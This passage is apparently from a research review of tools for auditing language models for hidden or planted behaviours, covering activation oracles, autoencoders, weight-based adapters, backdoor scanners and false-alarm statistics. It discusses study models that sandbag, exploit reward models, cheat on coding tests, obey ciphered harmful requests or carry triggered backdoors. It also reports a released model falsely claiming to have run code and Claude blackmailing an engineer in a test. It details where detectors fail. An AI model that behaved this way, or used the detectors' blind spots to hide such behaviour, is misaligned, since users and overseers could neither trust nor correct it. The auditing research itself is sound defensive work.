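A fourth test used six models that Karvonen and colleagues had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take risks in extreme sports, mixed with ordinary chat. The oracle was given the difference between the activations of the original and fine-tuned models, and it named the subject of the fine-tuning about as well as earlier internal methods did.

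Natural language autoencoders have had a harder test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of the model that exploits reward models, this time built on Claude Haiku 3.5, and had an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate it with different sets of tools. To succeed, the agent had to establish the root cause in its report, which was that the model knew of documented flaws in reward models and was exploiting them.

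| Training data the agent could search | Effect of the natural language autoencoder | Effect of the sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could find the root cause, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed | No help |
| Pretraining text only | No benefit, because searching the text already worked well | No reliable help |
| All training data | More wins | No help |

In the middle row, agents that could search only the pretraining text unexpectedly did better than agents that could search everything. The agents with all the data assumed that the fault came from later training and mostly looked there. Those with only the pretraining text searched for "reward model" and found the invented Oxford documents almost at once.

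The first row matters most for auditors of open-weight models. In a typical success, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, then read descriptions of the model's activations that referred to this as a known reward-model bias. Earlier agents had succeeded with a sparse autoencoder only when its training text included the Oxford documents, so the agents may have mainly been using it to search that text. This time, neither tool was trained on text containing those documents.

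There are two reasons for caution. First, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought an earlier marking scheme undervalued evidence from the model's internals, so they extended it to give credit for such evidence. They calibrated the grader on 22 reports they had marked by hand and then froze it. The change is reasonable, but an agent with only chat access can hardly supply that evidence. Second, the verbaliser began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the Oxford study. Some of what it wrote could have come from that knowledge and not from the activation it was describing. An auditor may not mind, as long as the lead is good, but a ready-made verbaliser for the original base model wouldn't have this knowledge and might do worse.

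### Tools that start from the weights

Shenoy and colleagues report that the agent succeeded in 59% of AuditBench runs with their introspection adapter, a higher rate than with any earlier tool. Without the agent, the adapter produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

Three further tests show more about what the adapter can and can't report:

- **Coded requests.** Nine models answered harmful requests if these arrived in a cipher, and otherwise behaved normally. A second program boiled the adapter's reports down to five guesses, which included the hidden compliance in 57.8% of runs and at least once for seven of the nine models. The reports never mentioned the cipher.
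- **The reward-model exploiter.** In an open copy built on Llama, the adapter brought out 16 of the 52 biases, while the model admitted to two without it. It never named the root cause.
- **The UK sandbaggers.** With the adapter attached, 33.0% of the models' answers described something like sandbagging. So did 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models that don't sandbag. The adapter didn't identify the specific sandbagging that the red team had trained in.

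The second result is nearly the opposite of what happened with natural language autoencoders on the same kind of model, which helped agents find the root cause but not many more of the individual biases. An auditor with both tools might do better than with either alone, though nobody seems to have tried using them together.

*LoRAcles* also reports the best results on AuditBench, and says its tool is the first with more than trivial success at describing triggers defined by meaning, such as a topic, rather than by a fixed string. The developers' model cards for some smaller versions give an idea of how much training this takes. A version trained on 2,500 LoRAs gave at least one correct answer for 8 of the 56 AuditBench models (14.3%), according to *loracle-ablation-N2500-loras*. A version trained on 5,000 did so for 14 of 56 (25.0%), according to *loracle-ablation-N5000-loras*. But on a separate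 test of recovering triggers in 20 models, the version trained on 5,000 did worse, with 3 successes instead of 8. Both versions are far smaller than the full tool and worked without an investigator agent, so their scores can't be compared with the adapter's 59%.

A much simpler method also does well on some of these models. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and keeps only the strongest component of each difference. The method scored 85–98% on document-trained AuditBench models and 18–38% on transcript-trained ones. Scaffolded text completion has a similar split. The two methods have little in common, so they probably both do well on the document-trained models because those models are easy to audit. A high average on AuditBench may therefore be weak evidence of how well a tool handles harder cases.

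Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, take a different approach. They train the suspect model on blatant examples of a behaviour, but let only a small random share of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour somewhere should pick it up more easily than one that doesn't. Their measure is

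R = (behaviour score after training a fraction of the weights) / (behaviour score after training all of them)

The first test used five pairs of models. One model in each pair misbehaved only when its system prompt said that nobody would review its answers. Ten kinds of prompting attack, with 100 answers each, couldn't tell the models in each pair apart, but training 5% of the weights did so for all five pairs. The second test used seven AuditBench models built on Qwen3-14B, chosen because they showed their planted behaviour clearly. The training examples showed related behaviours rather than the planted ones. For the model that criticises AI legislation, for instance, they were answers that dismissed internal safety checks. The method distinguished all seven models from the original Qwen, most clearly when 10–20% of the weights were trained.

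It also detected a behaviour that nobody had planted: Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. A large search for prompts had already found this behaviour, but had found no prompts that make the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights trained, R was 0.64 for the false claims of running code and 0.00 for each of the other two behaviours.

The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger but must suspect the behaviour, because someone has to write the examples. The method is therefore better for checking suspected behaviours than for finding unsuspected ones. Kane and colleagues haven't compared it with other tools in a realistic audit.

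### Why the later tools score higher

Some of the improvement comes from the choice of comparison. Shenoy and colleagues compare their 59% with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best internal one. The two comparison figures don't match the current version of AuditBench, where scaffolded text completion reaches 58.0%, and probably date from before the correction. A one-point lead on 56 models is too small to show that either tool is better, and the two scores may not come from the same set of models.

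An activation oracle, an earlier internal tool, trains only on an unmodified base model, whereas the adapter tested on AuditBench trained on 598 fine-tuned models in six categories. Those models were much like the AuditBench models but did not include them.

This practice helps more when the behaviours being tested resemble those used in training. On the smaller Qwen3-14B, adapters trained on seven categories correctly described 64.4% of new behaviours from those categories, but on AuditBench the rate levelled off at about 10%. Adding harmless role-play to the training of the Llama adapters cut their average rate on AuditBench from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues suspect that the harmless examples made the adapters less biased towards describing harmful behaviour. If so, part of the higher score came from a bias that matched the kind of behaviour researchers tend to plant.

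An earlier version of the method, in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences*, could describe narrow planted behaviours but didn't extend to new kinds. Shenoy and colleagues attribute the newer version's ability to do so more to larger models than to their other changes.

The adapter and the LoRAcle have two advantages that are more likely to last. They don't depend on the auditor finding a text that brings out the behaviour. They also output a sentence naming a behaviour, so the agent doesn't have to form a hypothesis from clues, which is where it often went wrong.

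Whether the adapter's success counts as evidence for looking inside the model depends partly on definition. Attaching an adapter requires access to the weights, but the adapter seems to work by getting the model to answer a question it would otherwise dodge, which is closer to very good prompting than to reading activations. On AuditBench, better automation of text completion added 23 points without any internal access, more than any internal tool is known to have added to chat. The secret words and the reward-model exploiter are the best evidence so far that internals can provide something prompting doesn't, but both are narrow tests.

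### What comparison would settle the question

AuditBench gave the agent one extra tool at a time. A real auditor would start with the best prompting available and want to know what an internal tool adds to it, and none of the 13 configurations tests that. A better experiment would give the same strong agent the same computing budget in three conditions:

1. scaffolded prompting alone, with the money saved on internal tools spent on more prompts
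2. scaffolded prompting and an internal tool that the agent can direct, with its own choice of texts and questions
3. scaffolded prompting and a sham version of that tool, which returns readings from a different fine-tuned model

The sham is needed because any tool that names plausible behaviours gives the agent ideas to test, and some will be right by luck. Only better results in the second condition than in the third would show that the information came from the target. Most targets should be transcript-trained models with KTO or something harder, since prompting alone already finds the planted behaviour in most of the others. People who didn't build any of the tools should choose the behaviours and how to plant them.

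Detecting a small benefit from adding a tool would take more models than the 56 in AuditBench. If the benefit varies between models with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average over 56 models would have a standard error of 30/√56, or about 4 points, so only a gain of about 8 points or more would be distinguishable from chance. Detecting a 5-point gain would take about 144 models, and more if several of them share a behaviour, as they do in AuditBench.

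*Pando* uses 720 small models, each of which answers yes or no according to a known rule about ten facts, such as a car's colour and horsepower. Some models give the true reason for their answer and others give a false one, so researchers can see whether an internal tool becomes more useful when a model's own explanations can't be trusted. The models are versions of Gemma with two billion parameters, and their rules are at most four steps deep. A tool that helped on them would still have to show the same advantage on large models with behaviours that take a whole conversation to appear.

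## What can be found in a finished release with no trusted earlier version

Most of the fine-tuned test models in the last section came with the clean model that researchers had made them from. Auditors of a real release often have no such model. They can usually download Meta's original to compare with an altered Llama that an individual has uploaded, but when Moonshot AI releases a new Kimi, the checkpoints it was developed from normally stay inside the company. Even when a developer publishes an earlier version, that version may already have the behaviour the auditor is looking for. The auditor also doesn't know in advance whether there is anything to find.

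### How much can depend on a reference model

LoRAcles and introspection adapters need an earlier version, and so do some tests of behaviour. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) studies poisoning that has no trigger phrase. The attacker adds 10 to 50 examples to the training data so that the model inserts chosen content into its answers on one task, such as mentioning Guatemala when it writes verse. The detector collects answers from the suspect model and from the earlier version it was fine-tuned from, then looks for a word or phrase that appears in at least 60% of the suspect model's answers and in none of the earlier version's.

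The researchers also tried the detector without that comparison. In both versions, they told it which task to check.

| | Poisoned models detected (of 108) | Checks on clean models that raised a false alarm (of 430) |
|---|---|---|
| With the original model | 64 | 0 |
| Without it | 107 | 96 |

The 96 false alarms came from 28 of the 30 clean models. Some phrases are common in answers to a given task, and without the original the detector can't distinguish them from planted ones.

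When the detector also had to work out which task was poisoned, it named the right task for 56 of the 108 poisoned models and flagged one of the 30 clean models. Many of the attacks it missed had barely worked. It caught 45 of the 53 attacks that put the planted content into most answers. Sun and colleagues also tried using the models' activations to find the poisoned task, but this did no better than comparing the models' outputs.

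### Oracles trained on an affected model

An activation oracle seems to avoid the need for a trusted earlier version, because an auditor can train the oracle on the release itself. In August 2026, Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues tested what happens when that release already has the behaviour the auditor is looking for.

The team used small OLMo models with one of two planted quirks, a preference for Italian food or a fixation on military submarines. Each quirk had seven versions, trained in different ways. The team trained one oracle from an Italian food model, one from a submarine model and one from a clean model. They then ran the quirky models on generic prompts, gave each oracle the activations, and had a language model guess the quirk from the oracle's answers.

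The oracle trained from the Italian food model rarely revealed the Italian food quirk, whichever version it was reading, but it revealed the submarine quirk about as well as the clean oracle did. The oracle trained from the submarine model showed the reverse pattern. Both oracles worked well in general and mainly missed the quirk of the model they were trained from. Subtracting the activations of the oracle's own starting model didn't help.

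Fornasiere and colleagues offer an explanation that they call speculative. Roughly,

activation = average activation + part specific to this text

The oracle's training questions are all about the text, so only the second part helps it answer. It learns to ignore whatever is present throughout training and never affects the right answer. That includes general features of how the model writes and, in an Italian food model, the Italian food as well.

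Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found the same kind of blind spot with the secret-word game. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, trained oracles on those copies, and compared them with an oracle trained on the original Qwen. For models that gave hints and had been fine-tuned only on the game, the results were:

| Oracle trained on | Exact word recovered |
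|---|---|
| The original model | 94% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% |

The gaps were smaller for models trained to refuse questions about the word, which every oracle found harder to read.

Bersia and Gaintseva could still detect the word inside the failing oracle with a simple classifier, but it dropped out in the later layers, before the oracle answered. So the oracle may have learned not to say the word, even though the phrase "learns to disregard" might suggest that it lost the information.

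An auditor who trains an oracle on a new release is in this position. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that they tested the worst case, in which the starting model shows the behaviour fully. An oracle trained on an early checkpoint might still report a behaviour that develops gradually, but the auditor would need access to that checkpoint. Sharing an oracle makes the problem worse, because every audit that reuses it has the same blind spots.

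It isn't clear how far other tools have the same weakness. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their natural language autoencoder on the reward-model exploiter itself, and it still helped agents find the cause. That is only one case, but a verbaliser's output is used to rebuild the activation, so its training does more to reward mentioning whatever the activation contains. A shared reader with an adapter for each model seems more vulnerable, because the adapter learns from the suspect model's own activations and its training also rewards only answers about the text.

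### Behaviour that no test input switches on

Even a perfect tool for reading activations can only show what the model computes on the texts it is given. Suppose one neuron adds up evidence that a trigger is present and passes on only the amount above 5. If ordinary texts score between 0 and 3, the neuron passes on exactly zero to later layers for all of them, as it would if there were no backdoor.

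This is why some impressive results don't transfer to real audits. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) discusses earlier work in which simple classifiers accurately separated a backdoored model's bad behaviour from its normal behaviour. Using such a classifier requires prompts that set off the backdoor, and an auditor who had those prompts would already have found the backdoor.

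Some behaviours leave a trace on unrelated text, as the Italian food quirk did, but others don't. When Fornasiere and colleagues took activations from prompts unrelated to the secret-word game, no oracle recovered any of the words, including the oracle trained on the clean model.

Even an auditor who knows what a backdoor does can't always find what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the auditor already knows the bad action and that the trigger is meaningful, such as a statement that the year is 2028, rather than a random string. Their method searches for changes to the activations that make the model take the action, then interprets them using a sparse autoencoder. It recovered the triggers in toy models but failed in more realistic ones.

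### Building a reference: activation-matched fine-tuning

If no clean earlier version exists, an auditor can try to make something like one. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, start from a public model that they assume is clean, which they call the anchor. They fine-tune it on about ten thousand ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect's. The copy learns how the suspect handles ordinary text. It doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, because almost nothing in those prompts sets it off. They then run both models on new prompts and score each one by how far apart the activations are:

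score = sum over layers of (1 − cosine similarity between the copy's activation and the suspect's)

The auditor reads the highest-scoring prompts and looks for a theme. The clearest example is a model trained to quote Voldemort whenever a user gushes about Harry Potter. Prompts that only mentioned Harry Potter scored far above normal, and so did prompts gushing about other fictional worlds. An auditor therefore doesn't have to test the exact trigger if some test prompts are close to it in meaning, which isn't possible when the trigger is a random string.

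The team ranked the same 518 groups of prompts for every suspect model. In the table, a score of 1 means the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour ranked highest.

| Suspect | Ranking score | Average for a random order |
|---|---|---|
| Eight backdoored models | 0.40–0.85 | 0.17–0.31 |
| Gemma-2, trained to sandbag | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| OLMo, trained to cheat on coding tests | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, as released | 0.30 | 0.16 |
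| DeepSeek-7B, as released | 0.22 | 0.16 |

The behaviour examined in the two released models was political censorship. In Qwen, prompts on sensitive Chinese topics stood out, and a second way of measuring distance raised its score to 0.54. DeepSeek's signal was so weak that no relevant group reached the top ten. Haselhorst and colleagues add that two models trained separately to refuse requests will differ on sensitive prompts anyway, so even Qwen's result can't show that someone installed the behaviour on purpose.

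The results on the planted cases may also overstate how well the method works. Claude wrote most of the prompts without being told about any trigger, but the researchers had it include a few groups close to the triggers because, they reasoned, any large collection would contain some. OLMo's perfect score is especially doubtful, because the model's last round of training focused almost entirely on the kind of task on which it stood out.

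The method has no false alarm rate for whole models because it ranks prompts and doesn't classify models. Even a clean model has a top ten. The paper treats the top 5% of scores as unusual, so about 26 of the 518 groups would stand out in any model, and a person has to decide whether they have anything in common. All the suspect models had between seven and nine billion parameters, and each audit requires fine-tuning a new copy.

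### Microsoft's scanner

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft needs no reference model and no training. It exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor.

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for how it picks each token. A backdoored model often reproduces its poisoned training examples, trigger included.
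2. It collects the strings that keep recurring in this output.
3. It puts pieces of those strings in front of ordinary questions and keeps the ten that look most like triggers. With a real trigger, the rest of the prompt gets little of its usual influence, the model becomes unusually sure of its next words, and the answer departs from the normal one.
4. It flags the model if any of the ten changes the answers by more than a set amount.

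The scanner found 36 of the 41 models (88%) that had been trained to repeat a fixed sentence when they saw a fixed phrase. It also found five of the six that wrote insecure code on cue, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. But with only 13 clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none.

Bullwinkel and colleagues planted 45 of the 47 backdoors themselves, using two tasks, and took the other two from Hugging Face. They stress that the scanner assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour. That is true of the search, but the last step used one measure for backdoors that produce fixed sentences and another for those that produce insecure code. Someone scanning an unknown release would have to choose a measure, or run several and accept more false alarms.

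Sun and colleagues ran the scanner's released code, unchanged, on models that Microsoft hadn't made. It found the trigger in two models with ordinary trigger phrases, but never extracted it from two models from a different study, whose backdoors worked every time. It also flagged none of the 18 models poisoned on a whole task, because it looks for a trigger phrase and these models have none. The text it extracted from each of the 18 did contain fragments of the planted content, so the models were leaking memorised examples as expected. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best on fixed outputs and may miss other types of backdoor, and recommends using it as one part of a wider defence.

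### Larger tests with no reference model

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their auditor has the weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but has no training data and no clean version of the model for comparison.

The simplest method tested worked best. It adds each candidate string to a set of test prompts and ranks the strings by how often the model misbehaves. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. But the researchers had included the trigger in the list of candidates, among about 24,000 random tokens, and had placed each candidate where the trigger belonged in the prompt. The result shows that auditors can often recognise a single-token trigger once they try it, which is much easier than finding a phrase they would never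 have thought of. Methods that used gradients to search for the trigger never found it. They converged on general-purpose jailbreaks, which are strings that make a model drop its safeguards whether or not it has a backdoor.

This also makes it less clear what counts as a false alarm. In one Qwen model trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random strings flipped the label, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. Hughes and colleagues suggest that a model whose labels change this easily is suspicious in itself, and a deployer might well reject it for that reason alone.

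The longest effort of this kind is TrojAI, which the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020. Research teams submitted detectors, and evaluators ran them on hidden sets of clean and backdoored models, first image classifiers and later language models. As Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, two approaches emerged:

- **Weight analysis** looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and does best on small models when the auditor has reference models to learn from. In large models, the traces of a backdoor become too faint to stand out.
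- **Trigger inversion** works backwards from the misbehaviour to an input that would cause it. It needs far more computing power but was arguably the more successful approach, especially as the models grew.

Reese, the programme's manager, told AFCEA, a US association for defence and intelligence technology, that trigger inversion can be used when "we have some sense of what the actions or what the triggers actually are".

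The programme's executive summary gives no overall detection or false alarm rate, and an average over such different contests would mean little for a new language model. Reese and colleagues call traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, because these models have too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation. The programme also found "natural" trojans, which are weaknesses that a model learns from patterns in its training data without anyone planting them. An attacker could exploit these like planted triggers, so a detector that flags one has found a real fault, but the finding is not evidence of sabotage.

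### What behavioural tests found in released Chinese models

Outsiders have found serious problems in real releases by studying outputs alone. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, evaluated three DeepSeek models. It compared them with American models, so it didn't need an earlier DeepSeek version. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions designed to divert them from the user's task. When CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking later that year, it found heavy censorship in Chinese and much less in English.

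The security company CrowdStrike found something closer to a hidden trigger. Its researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 to write code, then repeated the requests with political details irrelevant to code security. Without those details, 19% of the answers had security flaws, compared with about 27% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that this increase could be a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's line, and didn't conclude that anyone had planted it.

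CrowdStrike's method does not need a trusted earlier version because it compares the same model's responses to two prompts that differ in a single detail. Any auditor who can write such prompts can use the method on any model the day it comes out. However, someone has to think of the detail to change. CrowdStrike had good reason to try Tibet, but nobody would have guessed a random string.

Internal tools have produced less from real releases so far. Crosscoders found features for the Chinese Communist Party's positions in models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and activation-matched fine-tuning detected a weak sign of the same censorship, which anyone can observe by asking the models a few questions. No internal tool covered here has exposed a serious hidden behaviour in a major release that outsiders hadn't already seen in its outputs, though there may have been none to expose.

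### What a clean result licenses

Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 randomly chosen everyday prompts and the model never misbehaves. If it misbehaved on one such prompt in 1,000, the chance of seeing no misbehavior would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%. The auditor can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below one in 1,000 on prompts of that kind. The calculation doesn't cover a phrase that an attacker chose because ordinary users wouldn't type it.

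Looking inside the model can narrow this gap, but a clean scan is evidence only against the kinds of backdoor the scanner has been shown to catch. Suppose a deployer thinks one upload in 50 has a backdoor that produces a fixed output when given a trigger phrase. If Microsoft's scanner performs as well as it did in its own tests, a clean scan lowers the chance of such a backdoor to about one in 400. But the scanner caught none of the 18 models poisoned on a whole task, so if the deployer is worried about that kind of backdoor instead, a clean scan leaves the chance at one in 50.

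Both theory and experiment show that some forms of concealment can defeat inspection, even by an auditor who has all the weights.

A clean result can still support a decision. A deployer choosing between two similar files has good reason to prefer the one that passed a scan, and better reason if it also comes from a known source and matches the developer's original. The auditor can report which tools found nothing, on which inputs, and how often those tools catch each kind of planted behaviour, but with the tools available in late 2026 can't rule out hidden behaviour in a new model from an unfamiliar developer.

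## How accurate a tool must be and how it could be validated

Most open-weight releases probably have no planted behaviour, so if a regulator scanned all of them, even a small false alarm rate could produce more false flags than true ones.

### How many flags would be right

Suppose 500 models are released in a year and five have a planted behaviour. A tool with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate would flag, on average, 4.5 of those five and about 25 of the 495 clean models, so only about 15% of its flags would be right.

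The general formula is

share of flags that are right = p·d / (p·d + (1 − p)·f)

where p is the share of models with a planted behaviour, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. With p at 1% and d at 90%, the results are:

| False alarm rate | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5 | 24.8 | 15% |
| 1% | 4.5 | 5.0 | 48% |
| 0.5% | 4.5 | 2.5 | 65% |
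| 0.1% | 4.5 | 0.5 | 90% |

Better detection hardly changes this. At a 5% false alarm rate, only 17% of a tool's flags would be correct even if it caught all five models.

The figure of five in 500 is hypothetical, and nobody has a good estimate of the real rate. If 50 of the 500 models had a planted behaviour, two thirds of the same tool's flags would be correct. So a tool might work well on uploads from anonymous accounts, where planted behaviours may be more common, and badly on releases from established companies.

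How accurate the tool must be also depends on what people do with a flag. A 15% chance is still fifteen times the starting rate, which is a good reason to investigate the flagged model further. A deployer with an equally good alternative could reasonably switch. But a regulator who published all the flags would wrongly accuse the developers of about 25 clean models.

Running a second tool on the flagged models would reduce false alarms. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first tool's, about four of the affected models and one clean one would be flagged by both, and 77% of those flags would be correct. However, two tools that use the same activations, or that learned from similar test models, will probably share some mistakes.

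### How many clean models a test needs

If a tool wrongly flags 1% of clean models, the chance that it flags none of n clean models is 0.99^n, which falls below 5% when n reaches about 300. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 1%, a developer therefore needs to test the tool on about 300 clean models and get no false flags. If there is one false flag, the number needed rises to about 475. Showing that the rate is below 0.5% takes about 600 clean models with no false flags.

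Published tests are much smaller. Microsoft's backdoor scanner, for example, raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that result is consistent with a false alarm rate as high as about 20%. At that rate, fewer than one in twenty flags would be correct in the example above.

The validation sample must consist of different models, not repeated checks on one model, because the aim is to measure how many models the tool wrongly flags. Even 300 fine-tuned copies of one Llama model would provide little evidence of how the tool behaves on a Kimi model.

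A benchmark in which every model has a planted behaviour, such as AuditBench, can't measure false alarms. AuditBench's investigator must always submit ten guesses, so for a model with no planted behaviour, all ten would be false alarms.

### False claims from natural language autoencoders

A tool that writes prose can also get individual sentences wrong. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested the four natural language autoencoders that Anthropic released for open-weight models. A language model split each description of an activation into separate claims and compared them with the text that the activation came from. Another model received only the description and had to pick the text's true continuation from ten candidates.

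| Target model | Claims that the text contradicted or didn't support | True continuation picked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

A description can be informative even when most of its claims fail the check. One text explained that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The autoencoder's description conveyed that the text was giving someone's real name, but it gave three wrong names, including "Kristopher Ellis".

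Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that their autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 was right more often about the theme of a text than about its details. For a passage about Korean historical records, the description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The researchers also ran the autoencoder on each of the last ten tokens of a text and found that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared at several of them. They therefore read the descriptions for themes and give more weight to claims that recur.

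The reconstructor was also tested as a way to check claims. Deleting a true claim from a description usually reduced the accuracy of the rebuilt activation more than deleting a false one did, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

All these tests cover claims that an auditor can check by reading the text. The most valuable claims in an audit are about things the text doesn't contain, such as a model's suspicion that it is being tested. Lek and colleagues' method would count even a true claim of that kind as unsupported, so their percentages aren't error rates for claims about a model's hidden reasoning. Nobody has measured those error rates directly, and the results on claims about the text give little reason to trust claims about hidden reasoning.

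More training may not reduce false claims. On the Claude models, their rate stayed roughly flat during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, the share of unsupported claims rose as reconstruction improved, even though the descriptions became more informative.

They point to a weakness in the training reward. The reconstructor has to produce a single vector, and if μ is the average of all the activations that fit a description, the lowest average error it can achieve is

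2 − 2|μ|

If an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, a description that narrows this down to east or west is informative. But the average of east and west is zero, so the error stays at 2 and the description's score doesn't improve. Lek and colleagues' alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and rewards descriptions that help it remove the noise, so ruling out north and south improves the score. In their tests on three models, this kept most of the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported claims. The new reward still doesn't check whether a claim is true, and the researchers accept that it may reward unsupported wording.

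### From descriptions to a flag

An auditor also needs a rule for turning many descriptions into one verdict. To test whether Opus 4.6 recognised evaluations without saying so, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript, had the autoencoder describe them, and flagged the transcript if even one description indicated awareness of a test. The rule also flagged two of the 50 ordinary coding transcripts they used as controls (4%). Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the descriptions had picked up the topic of the conversation rather than awareness of being tested.

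With only 50 controls, the true false alarm rate could be from about 0.5% to 14%. The rate also depends on how much of the transcript the auditor reads. If errors at different tokens were independent, an auditor who read 500 tokens instead of 50 would wrongly flag about a third of clean transcripts. Errors are probably not fully independent, but any published false alarm rate still needs to include the rule for flagging a transcript and the amount of text the auditor read.

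The rule can also miss cases. In a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer, the rule flagged fewer transcripts than Claude's own written remarks did, because the 50 tokens often did not include the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

### When an oracle's answer doesn't come from the activations

The wording of a question can affect an activation oracle's answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that scores moved by about 10% in either direction when they reworded a question. For example, they asked why the assistant had given an answer, then asked whether it had done so out of ethical concern. The second wording supplies an explanation that the oracle can accept. They trained these oracles on a single narrow dataset, which probably made the problem worse.

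*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) tested the public Qwen oracles on more realistic tasks. In one set of 77 probes, about half of the answers were too vague to be wrong, such as a claim that the target model was uncertain about its calculations. Others were specific and absurd. One described the target as considering how many eggs two hens had laid, when it was working on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan.

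Correct answers can be misleading too. An oracle may just reconstruct the nearby text and answer from that, which researchers call text inversion. If the text has just mentioned modular arithmetic and the oracle answers that the model is unsure about it, the auditor could have learned as much by reading the text.

Jakkli and colleagues designed a test to separate the two. They wrote 25 pairs of problems, one complete and one with a key fact missing, and found 54 snippets of reasoning that would fit either version, such as "That means we only need to". They ran the target on the incomplete problem, inserted a snippet from the complete one, and asked the oracle whether the model lacked information. The snippet's tokens were identical in both cases, so the oracle could detect the difference only from the activations.

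The oracle reported missing information for 57% of the snippets when a fact was missing and for 59% when nothing was. Its verdict was the same under both conditions in 53 of the 54 cases, so it would have been useless for detecting missing information.

In another test, the target's earlier reasoning was edited so that it would change its mind for a different reason, while the tokens given to the oracle stayed the same. The oracle's answer changed correctly in 8 of 15 cases, but each time it repeated a keyword from just before those tokens. On simple arithmetic with no written reasoning, the oracle repeatedly predicted numbers such as 10 and 12, whatever the problem.

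An oracle can also answer from information in its own weights. Jakkli and colleagues applied oracles to Qwen models that give false answers on subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. The oracles produced the censored facts, but their answers were at least as good when the researchers gave them no activations. An oracle for Qwen starts as a copy of Qwen, so it already contains the same information, and training it as an oracle seems to have weakened its refusals. An auditor who skipped the test without activations could easily have presented the answers as proof of what the target was hiding.

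The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, recommends two standard checks: testing the oracle on tasks it can't solve by reconstructing the text, and running it with no activations. Both require few resources and would also suit natural language autoencoders, although an autoencoder's verbaliser isn't given a question, so it has no hint from which to build a plausible answer.

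### The case that oracles can improve

*Building Better Activation Oracles*, co-written by Nanda, accepts most of these criticisms but argues that better training can fix much of the problem. It blames a dataset of questions about system prompts on which the original oracles were trained. Many of the answers may not be recoverable from the activations, in which case the training rewards guessing. For the replacement dataset, Claude Sonnet 4.6 splits a passage of the target model's reasoning in two and writes a question about the second part, aiming for one that the text of the first part doesn't answer but the activations plausibly could.

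They also released AObench, a set of tests for oracles. One test, similar to the missing-information experiment, gives the oracle identical tokens from different contexts and measures whether its answers change. With the new dataset alone, the overall score rose from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. With activations from several layers and some smaller changes, it reached 0.435. A separate measure of how well the oracle avoids invented content rose from 68.8% to 84.6%. These are real improvements, but the same team built the oracle and the benchmark, it calls the gains in capability marginal, and its oracles still invent things frequently.

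*Building Better Activation Oracles* also disputes one of the negative results. The Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to everything, which hides information contained in the probabilities behind the answer. On a test for flattery, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. But when the researchers ranked cases by how close the oracle came to answering "Yes", a flattering case outranked an honest one 83% of the time (an AUC of 0.83). Jakkli and colleagues had reported an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.60 on a similar task, so the dispute isn't fully settled.

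An AUC of 0.83 would still be far too low for screening. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a tool with that AUC catches about 38% of cases at a 5% false alarm rate and about 11% at 0.5%.

### Asking for a confidence score

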